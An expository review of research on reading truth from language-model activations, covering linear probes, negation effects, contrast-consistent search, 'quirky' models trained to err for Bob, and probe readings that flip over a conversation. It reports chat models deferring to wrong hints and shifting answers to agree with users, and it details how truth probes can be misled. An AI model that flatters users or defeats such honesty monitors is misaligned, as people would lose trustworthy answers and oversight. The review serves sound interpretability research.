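The experiment differs from the test with Nora and Sam in two ways. The log showed the outcome beside every forecast, so the models never had to check a statement against stored facts to detect an error. Guan also asked whether a claim was true, not what the speaker would say next. A model can rate the statement that gold's symbol is Au as certainly true and still predict that Nora will get it wrong. The forecasting record barely changed most ratings of established scientific statements, which already scored 77 to 89.

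Other studies of chat models give mixed results on how they treat sources. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models adjusted to two partners who differed in how much they left unsaid, though Claude adjusted only slightly. Models may respond less sensibly when the prompt states how reliable a source is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt described the source as right 0% of the time, which should count against that answer. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model's score for following wrong hints rose from 1.3% to 58.6% as the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%. Qwen3-32B followed hints from low- and high-reliability sources at similar rates.

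Training can improve this skill. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had models build profiles of other AI agents from their past answers, and used reinforcement learning to make them better at it. With this method, the small Qwen 3-4B outperformed a model eight times its size that had no access to the agents' histories. Because of the added training, this result can't be credited to pretraining. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) doesn't isolate the effects of pretraining either, because it tested preferences between sources only in chat versions of 13 open models. Guan points out that separating the effects of pretraining and later training will require comparing base and chat versions of the same models.

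The closest evidence from models trained only to predict text is the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, but those small transformers had learned each speaker's track record from many training examples. A base model would have to judge Nora and Sam from a single sentence each, by checking Berlin against what it knows about France. The test needs only next-token probabilities, so anyone with an open base model could run it. A probe could also check whether the model represented Nora's statement as false, although truth readings can shift during a conversation.

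## Reading true and false from a model's activations

Researchers have to look at a base model's activations to find out whether it represents Nora's claim about France as false, because its predictions about her could change for other reasons. Most use a linear probe, which scores a sentence by how far the model's activations for it lie along a single truth direction.

### Building a probe from two averages

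The researchers write sentences in pairs, giving each country its real capital in one sentence and a wrong one in the other. Each city should appear in true sentences as often as in false ones, because otherwise the probe could learn that sentences ending in "Berlin" are usually false. The model reads each sentence on its own, and the researchers record the activations at the full stop, often in a middle layer. They average the activations for the true sentences ($\mu^+$) and for the false ones ($\mu^-$), then subtract:

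$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Ravfogel and colleagues used the same kind of difference to steer Llama 3 8B. To classify a new sentence with activations $x$, the probe measures $x$ from the midpoint $m$ between the two averages:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot (x - m)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A result above 0.5 means "true". Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough for an example.

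| Sentence | Activations |
|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | (3.2, 1.9) |
| The capital of Italy is Rome. | (2.8, 2.1) |
| The capital of France is Berlin. | (0.9, 1.2) |
| The capital of Italy is Madrid. | (1.1, 0.8) |

The true sentences average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so the truth direction is (2, 1) and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). Suppose "The capital of Spain is Lisbon" has activations (1.5, 1). Its score is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × (−0.5) = −1.5. σ turns this into 0.18, so the probe classifies the sentence as false. Nobody has calibrated the scores, so the 0.18 isn't the model's own confidence.

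A common alternative is logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels. If the sentences also differ in another feature whose direction in the activations overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel that feature's effect. The tilt can improve classification, but it makes the result a less accurate estimate of the model's truth direction.

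### Testing a probe on new subjects

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on OPT 6.7b, a base model from Meta. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, the probes were small neural networks, and the data were 6,084 statements about six subjects: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Azaria and Mitchell trained the probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. Accuracy was fairly high, although a probe that had learned only facts about the first five subjects should have failed. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the test on the base model LLaMA 30b, accuracy in the last layer ranged from 72% for animals and companies to 87% for cities. It was 97% on an added set of statements about capitals, but that set overlapped substantially with the one about cities. They kept the best of ten probes each time, which biases these figures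 upward.

Plausibility could explain all of this. A false statement such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom" is also unlikely text, so a probe that detected unlikely text would do well on every subject.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed their datasets to separate these explanations. They tested the base models Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B on simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They also included versions with "not" and pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or". To control for word frequency, they sampled the countries in the false city statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

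In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and similar statements with "smaller") classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. This is some of the best evidence that a base model has more than a list of facts, because the two tasks share almost no words and need different knowledge. In the smallest model, activations for the number statements instead clustered by features such as whether the sentence contained the word "eighty".

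Negated statements were the main test of whether the probes detected truth or only plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for plain city statements but −0.63 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts. These probes separated true from false statements well on plain translations, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less probable. Plausibility therefore can't explain everything the truth probes detected. However, the statements were all uncontroversial, so a probe for what is commonly believed would have given the same results as a probe for truth.

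### Making a false statement count as true

To test whether the models use what the probes detect, Marks and Tegmark first located the activations that affected the answer. They gave the models a prompt that labelled some statements TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. In Llama 2 13B, copying activations from the end of the statement and from its full stop moved the answer towards TRUE.

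Next, while the model labelled statements about Spanish words, they added the truth direction to the activations at those positions for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They measured how much of the gap between true and false statements this closed. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.42, it closes 1.02 of the 1.2 gap, for a score of 0.85. Each direction below is a difference between averages.

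| Source of the direction | 13B, false made true | 13B, true made false | 70B, false made true | 70B, true made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

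So a direction learned from cities could make the models treat false translations almost like true ones. Logistic regression directions had much weaker effects in the 13B model (0.33 and 0.52 for cities with and without "not"), although the probes were about as accurate.

The direction for likely text, in the last row, had nothing to do with facts, yet it moved false statements towards TRUE nearly as well as some truth directions did. The test used only plain translations, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95, so plausibility could explain part of the effect. Plausibility does not explain the 70B model's change from TRUE to FALSE well, because there the truth directions scored at least 0.89 and the direction for likely text only 0.27.

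The prompt also asked the models to judge statements. A base model that uses a truth direction to do this might not use it to predict what Nora will say about gold.

### What the word "not" does to a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann based their case against probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy of their probes on LLaMA 30b, where guessing would score about 50%.

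| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, negated company statements in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

For the last column, the training data even included the plain versions of the test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature other than truth that correlates with it in plain sentences.

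A score well below 50% suggests that this feature might be whether the country and city belong together. "The capital of France is not Paris" is false, but France and Paris do belong together. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent such a "close association" separately from truth, although the two always match in sentences without "not".

The two-number example can illustrate this. Suppose both numbers are measured from the midpoint, so that the first is positive when the city and country belong together and the second is positive when the sentence is true.

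| Sentence | Activations | Score from a probe trained on plain sentences, (2, 1) | Score from a probe trained on all four kinds, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The capital of France is Berlin. | (−1, −0.5) | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| The capital of France is not Paris. | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 |
| The capital of France is not Berlin. | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 (wrong) | 0.5 |

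The first probe labels every true negated sentence as false and every false one as true, even though the second number encodes whether the sentence is true. In the second probe's training data, association is equally common in true and false sentences, so it cancels out of the averages.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, made a similar argument with two directions, working mainly with the chat version of Llama 3 8B. One direction ($t_G$) separates true from false in all sentences, while the other ($t_P$) reverses when the sentence contains "not":

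$$x \approx c + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. For simple statements about capitals, $\tau p$ is +1 exactly when the sentence names the right city, so the second direction could simply represent association. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on this idea separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

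### Wrong in early layers, right in later ones

Later work suggests that the two directions matter most at a particular stage of the model's computation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four chat models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements. But on negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well.

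We would expect this from the two-number example if truth grows relative to association. If association has strength $a$ and truth has strength $t$, a probe trained on plain sentences gives "The capital of France is not Paris" a score proportional to $a^2 - t^2$, which is wrong when association is stronger and right when truth is stronger.

In a similar measurement, Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. The two-direction account may therefore be correct at layer 12 but describe a transition rather than the model's final representation of truth.

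The base model Llama 2 13B shows a similar progression, so the progression doesn't depend on chat training. Marks and Tegmark found that plain and negated city statements separated along opposite directions in its early layers, then at right angles, and finally along roughly the same direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for plain statements and the general one were more consistent with each other in more capable models.

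Word association therefore explains the results of early-layer probes well, but it poorly explains those of later probes that work on both kinds of sentence. A single early-layer reading would be a bad way to check whether a model knows that Berlin is not the capital of France.

Poulis and colleagues also tested how well truth probes work on statements that take more computation to check. Without instructions in the prompt, a layer-25 probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. Word frequency can't easily explain this transfer, although correct sums are probably also more likely text than incorrect ones. But probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed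 by five cities, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The truth signal may be missing when the model hasn't worked out the answer, or it may take a form that a probe trained on easier statements can't read.

The truth directions also depended on the prompt. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple city statement and "Answer:" after it produced directions nearly at right angles to those found without the question. Adding only the question left them close to the originals. At "Answer:", the probe may partly be detecting the reply the model is about to give.

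### General and narrow directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can have one truth direction shared by many subjects and others that work for only a few. They mainly used the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. One pair is "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France".

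Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. But probes trained on these types did only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user, and on a dataset that labeled true statements as lies because the user had asked for dishonesty.

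A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence for a general truth direction. However, one dataset labels true statements as lies, so a single direction that fits all the labels can't be tracking only whether statements are true.

The transfer between the five types has other possible explanations too. The researchers made some false statements by adding "not" to true ones, so the word itself is a clue to falsehood that several types share. That word alone can't produce an AUROC of 0.99, because many false statements don't contain it. But those statements are usually less likely text than the true ones, and the study didn't test plausibility separately. The fiction statements suggest another explanation. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true even though Frodo is fictional, so the types could share agreement with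 well-known texts rather than truth.

To predict which probes would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. The ordinary measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It predicted transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56, where 1 would be perfect). They did much better by weighting each part of the activations by how much it varies in the test data:

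$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probe directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first coordinate of the activations has a variance of 100 in the test data and the second has a variance of only 0.01, the weighted cosine is +0.98, because the directions differ only in the second coordinate, which hardly varies.

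The weighted cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), which shows that two directions can look unrelated and still classify sentences alike. But the formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies that data well, another probe whose scores correlate with it will naturally do well too. The calculation also needs a probe trained on the test subject, so nobody can use it to predict whether a probe will work on a subject that has no labelled examples.

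To find narrow directions, the researchers trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They first removed directions that worked for all the datasets, then those that worked for smaller groups of datasets. Some of the remaining directions were accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the others. So a model with a direction that works for both France and arithmetic may also have one that works only for geography.

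They then steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Narrow directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because it mixed factual truth with agreement with users. On this evidence, a direction that detects falsehoods well across subjects may have little effect on how the model answers.

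### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two classes must label every sentence true or false, even one about a city that doesn't exist. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third class for statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models, some base and some chat versions, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

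Standard probes often confidently classified these as true or false, even when the researchers allowed them to abstain. The probes also produced confident classifications at words such as "city", before the sentence contained a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained one detector for each class, using the activations at every word and learning which words were informative. Together, the three detectors generalised better to new subjects than the standard probes.

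They also steered the models just before the last part of a statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and compared the effect on the correct ending with that on a random ending of the same length. Steering along the direction from their "true" detector had a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a simple difference between averages. This tests ordinary text prediction, unlike Marks and Tegmark's test, which used TRUE or FALSE labels.

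Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a third kind of signal, in addition to those for true and false, and that the directions for true and false are not opposites. Both conclusions call for caution. The models have almost certainly never seen the strings "Staakess" and "Marbate", so the third detector might be responding to unfamiliar words. An obscure but real city would be a better test.

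Adding a third class can also make opposites look unrelated. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, −3), then true and false are exactly opposite. But the true point minus the average of the other two is (1.5, 1.5), and the same calculation for the false point gives (−1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to the first. The detectors in the study used a different fitting method, but they also separated each class from everything else, so the same effect could explain some of the result.

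### Probes that judge a model's own answers

Bhandari and colleagues (*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, 2026) tried to train a probe on one set of questions so that it would work on others. Their models were small chat models, and the probes judged answers that the models had written themselves. Ordinary probes can score well on such answers by detecting something that only correlates with correctness, such as length when right answers tend to be short.

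To prevent this, they appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. They balanced the data so that each word followed right and wrong answers equally often. They trained the probes on TriviaQA questions and tested them on two other collections, HaluEval and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The table gives the AUROC.

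| Chat model | New questions | Probe with "True" or "False" added | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The new probes, which were small neural networks, transferred better in five of the six cases, but none came close to the scores researchers get with simple statements about cities. They also beat linear probes in five cases, so Bhandari and colleagues infer that a single linear direction misses part of the signal. On Gemma, reducing the activations to 16 dimensions preserved about three-quarters of the probe's advantage over chance on HaluEval but left no significant transfer to PopQA.

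The balancing doesn't remove shortcuts as completely as claimed. The label can still be predicted from answer length combined with the added word, though no longer from length alone. If 70% of short answers are right, then "True" is correct after 70% of short answers, and a neural network can learn that combination. A linear probe has more trouble learning it, for the same reason that no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model before normalisation. So the advantage of neural networks might come partly from the labelling scheme. Better transfer to new questions is still evidence of something more general than a quirk of TriviaQA, but that could be how familiar the model is with the subject.

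### Base and chat versions compared

Few of these studies compare base and chat versions of the same model. Poulis and colleagues chose chat models because they follow instructions better, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad average their main results over both kinds. Ying and colleagues compare the two most directly, using three Llama and two Qwen models.

In every model family, probes on the five types of statement worked best at the same layer before and after chat training. This suggests that pretraining largely determines the layer where truth is easiest to read.

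Chat training more clearly affected how well those probes judged answers that had changed to agree with a user. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on the statement types other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on such answers, which is too low for reliable detection. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 and 0.59. The Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers limited the size of the probe's weights more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models agree with users more often, but they didn't test whether it causes the behaviour.

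Base models also lost more of the signal in their later layers than chat models did. A base model's last layers may represent more about the next word than about whether the sentence was true. This could be one reason probes on LLaMA 30b, a base model, did so badly with negation, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of its 60 layers. The middle layers are therefore a better place to start when probing a base model for Nora's mistake about France.

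## Whether the signal is truth or what some speaker believes

A probe that scores "The capital of France is Berlin" as false might be tracking truth, what most people say, what a well-informed author would write, or what the speaker in the text thinks. All four usually match on the uncontroversial statements used to build probes, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing statements where they differ.

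| Statement | True | Most people would say it | An informed author would write it | Nora, who puts France's capital in Berlin, would say it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| Stress and excess acid cause most stomach ulcers (in text from before 1980). | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

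The ulcer case is the hardest because nobody labelling statements in 1980 could have supplied the right label. Doctors only later found that a bacterium causes many ulcers. At best, a probe fitted to labels learns to reproduce what the labellers knew.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. "Yes" and "No" can't both be right answers to a clear question, and they hoped that few things in a model's activations other than truth would obey this rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

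1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Is Berlin the capital of France? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Is Berlin the capital of France? No" ($x^-$).
2. Record the model's activations at the end of each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns activations into a probability $p$ of being true, choosing its weights to minimise the average over all questions of

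$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises a pair of probabilities that don't add up to one. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.8 to "No" in the Berlin pair, each term is 0.01 and the loss is 0.02. Giving 0.5 to both would make the loss 0.25. The probe's probability for "Yes" is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, here 0.15, so it answers "No". The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

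Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after adjusting for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. GPT-J, the only ordinary base model in the group, had lower results, with 61.7% for CCS, 56.0% for its own answers and 78.1% for the probe with labels. Most of the datasets had little to do with facts like capitals. Some tasks, for example, were to judge whether a film review was positive or to choose the ending that suited a story.

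In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained further to answer questions, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate (82.1% before and 83.8% after). In UnifiedQA, at least, CCS was therefore reading something other than the answer the model was about to give. The wrong answers had little effect on the other models, so their results couldn't show whether the same was true of them.

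The signal could still be human opinion. Burns guessed that the truth-like features in current models correspond roughly to what a human would call true, and that only a future model with superhuman knowledge would also represent its own conclusions. He expected such a model to contain only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and tell apart. For instance, on a question too hard for any person, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give one near 0% or 100%.

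### Any property satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't pick out truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question. A probe that gives $h$ to the "Yes" version and $1 - h$ to the "No" version has a loss of exactly zero, whatever the property is. Here are three such probes applied to the Berlin pair:

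| Property *h* | *p* for "Yes" | *p* for "No" | First term | Second term | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer is yes | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | 0² = 0 | No |
| Nora would answer yes | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 | Yes |
| The question names a city beginning with B | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 | Yes |

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes whose outputs fall in between. Suppose we replace each output of the probe that gave 0.1 and 0.8 with one minus itself, giving 0.9 and 0.2. The answer changes from "No" to "Yes", but the first term stays at 0.01. In the original loss, the second term rises to 0.04, because the formula lowers the loss for probabilities near 0 but not for those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this, and in their version the second term doesn't change either. With the corrected loss, any set of answers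 can therefore be produced by reversing some of the probe's answers, without changing the loss.

The theorems extend Levinstein and Herrmann's point about impostors to every yes-or-no property, but they only prove that such probes exist. A linear probe can use only information that a model's activations encode linearly, and they might not encode "names a city beginning with B" that way. Experiments are needed to determine which property a probe finds in practice.

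### Banana, shed and Alice

The main model in these experiments was Chinchilla 70B, a base model from DeepMind. On ordinary prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative, CCS and two simpler methods without labels were accurate. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

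Both versions of a question end in the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability, and the first term of the loss would penalise it. To reach low loss, the probe has to give high scores to "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and low scores to the other two combinations. A linear probe can do this only if the activations already contain a direction for the combination, and Chinchilla's apparently did.

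Because "Banana" would be unlikely to appear in a real dataset, the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods recovered Alice's opinion, and the review had little effect on their output. With Chinchilla, mentioning her opinion once was enough. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar result.

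Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the final answer, rather than finding a representation of her beliefs.

A third experiment removed that shortcut by never stating Alice's opinion on the text being sorted. Alice sorted short texts by topic, and according to the worked examples, she disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted her wrong answer, although CCS did well on other topics. The two simpler methods stayed accurate. However, each prompt ended with "Alice says" and a choice. If Alice would choose wrongly, a sentence reporting that choice is true, so a probe that tracked the truth of the whole sentence would also seem to follow Alice. The same ambiguity affects "Nora says that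 the capital of France is Berlin", which is an accurate report of a false claim.

The consistency rule may contribute little to CCS's successes. One of the simpler methods finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most, without requiring probabilities to add up. Its predictions matched CCS's more often than those of two unrelated methods with the same accuracy would match each other. Both methods seem to find whatever is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) is one later attempt to remove prominent but irrelevant features.

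Labels solve the banana problem because a probe that tracks bananas predicts them poorly. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments. But labels on easy facts can't distinguish truth from what an informed author would write.

### Does a base model have a view of its own?

These results led researchers to argue online about whether a base model has any knowledge of its own for a method to find. One position, close to Andreas's, is that it doesn't, because training rewards a base model only for imitating whatever produced its training text. That might be a single author, an author with an editor, the many contributors to a Wikipedia page, or a character in someone's fiction. On this view, a search through the model's activations can find only simulations of people, and a base model has no consistent point of view of its own, though further training as an assistant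 might give it one.

The reply is that simulating people well requires a picture of the world they live in, because facts affect what happens to people even when they are wrong about those facts. Suppose Nora takes a train to Berlin to watch the French parliament, and everyone in the story believes that it meets there. The next paragraph probably has her standing outside a German building, confused, and a model that used only the characters' beliefs would predict it badly.

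A shared picture is also simpler to store than a separate one for every speaker. Most speakers are wrong about very little, so a model can learn one map of Europe and the few ways each speaker departs from it. Even the novel that makes Berlin the capital of France keeps the Alps in the same place.

Sceptics can accept most of this and still ask how a model trained only on human text could know a fact that its sources get wrong. A partial answer is that text contains evidence as well as opinions. Case reports from the 1970s might have contained hints about ulcers that no textbook drew together, and a model that used them might predict later case reports better. But a shared picture that is useful for predicting text will also include things that aren't facts. Many authors agree that sunlight destroys vampires, and this helps a model predict text just as the boiling point of water does. The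 model may not store facts and fictions in recognisably different ways.

The two positions hardly differ on the capital of France, because the shared picture drawn from human text has Paris as the capital, whether we call that picture the model's knowledge or an informed human consensus. They do differ on the cause of stomach ulcers, where the medical consensus was once wrong. One way to test them would be to train a base model only on old text and look for a signal that matches later discoveries where they contradict the consensus of the time.

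The participants came close to a compromise. Perhaps the model forms something like a weighted average of informed opinion around its middle layers, then adjusts it to suit the speaker. On Nora's page, the middle layers would represent Paris as the capital and later layers would shift the prediction towards Berlin. Halawi and colleagues' results fit this well, since false examples hurt GPT-J's accuracy mainly in its later layers, but those examples had no named speaker.

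### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned each of eight base models (six sizes of Pythia, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) on 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a wrong rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob's rule for addition counts a sum as right if its first digit is one too high, as in 37 + 15 = 62. The resulting models aren't chat models, but they are no longer pure base models.

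The researchers considered three ways such a model might store what Alice and Bob think:

- It represents each person's answers only when that person is in the text. A probe could then never find the truth in Bob's contexts.
- It represents both people's answers all the time.
- It always represents the truth, or the view of some typical speaker, and changes it at the end to suit the context. They called this the "Chameleon" hypothesis, and it is nearly the same as the compromise.

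They trained probes only on Alice's contexts, where the truth and the model's output agree, and then applied them to Bob's, where the two often differ. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would match Bob's answers even when they were false.

Most probes tracked the truth rather than Bob's answers. Each method's score is the share it recovered of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers, which had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, which had 0.89. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.85. With training only on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 75%, for an AUROC of 0.79.

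Probes in the middle layers tended to keep tracking the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. This fits an adjustment that happens late. The truth was still present at the final layer, where a new probe fitted to correct labels in Bob's contexts could read it almost as well as in Alice's (0.862 against 0.867). But a direction learned from Alice didn't always point to the truth in the later layers when Bob was speaking.

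Other results support the idea that the model always represents both people's answers. Probes trained to read Bob's answers in his contexts didn't simply switch to the model's correct output when Alice appeared. Joshi and colleagues' small transformers likewise seemed to compute both a true and a false answer for each speaker. But these models had to represent only two people or two groups of speakers. A real base model is trained on text by millions of authors, and Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that it represents the opinions of, say, Jennifer Aniston in most contexts. With so many speakers, representing one central view with adjustments seems much more feasible.

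The fine-tuning could also have created part of the signal the probes found. It trained the models to answer correctly in Alice's contexts, which might have strengthened a truth signal that was weaker in the original models.

The question set closest to the Berlin example was the least informative. Each question was whether a city was the capital of its region, and Bob's rule was to pick the region's largest city, much as someone might pick Sydney for Australia. The models had trouble learning this mistake, so the low and high benchmarks were almost equal for hard questions, at 0.89 and 0.93, and the share of the gap recovered was mostly noise.

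CCS did worse than probes trained with labels. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones. It recovered only 15% when trained on everyone's questions without labels, which was supposed to be its advantage. As in the banana experiment, adding a second pattern to the data seems to have led it to find something else.

### Readings that flip during a conversation

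Bob's errors came from training. A conversation can have a similar effect on a chat model without changing its parameters, and the truth reading may change too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer, recorded the activations at "Yes" or "No", and fitted a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

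The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. A probe trained without such prompts then rated false answers to new science questions as more factual than true ones. The probe may have measured only which answer was appropriate. To rule this out, they included opposite-day prompts in the probe's training data, so that it had to track facts whichever answer the prompt called for.

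The improved probe still flipped in longer conversations. In one, the model claimed to be conscious, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions related to the conversation it began rating the non-factual answers as factual. The model's own answers changed similarly. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

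| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra result is the cleaner one.

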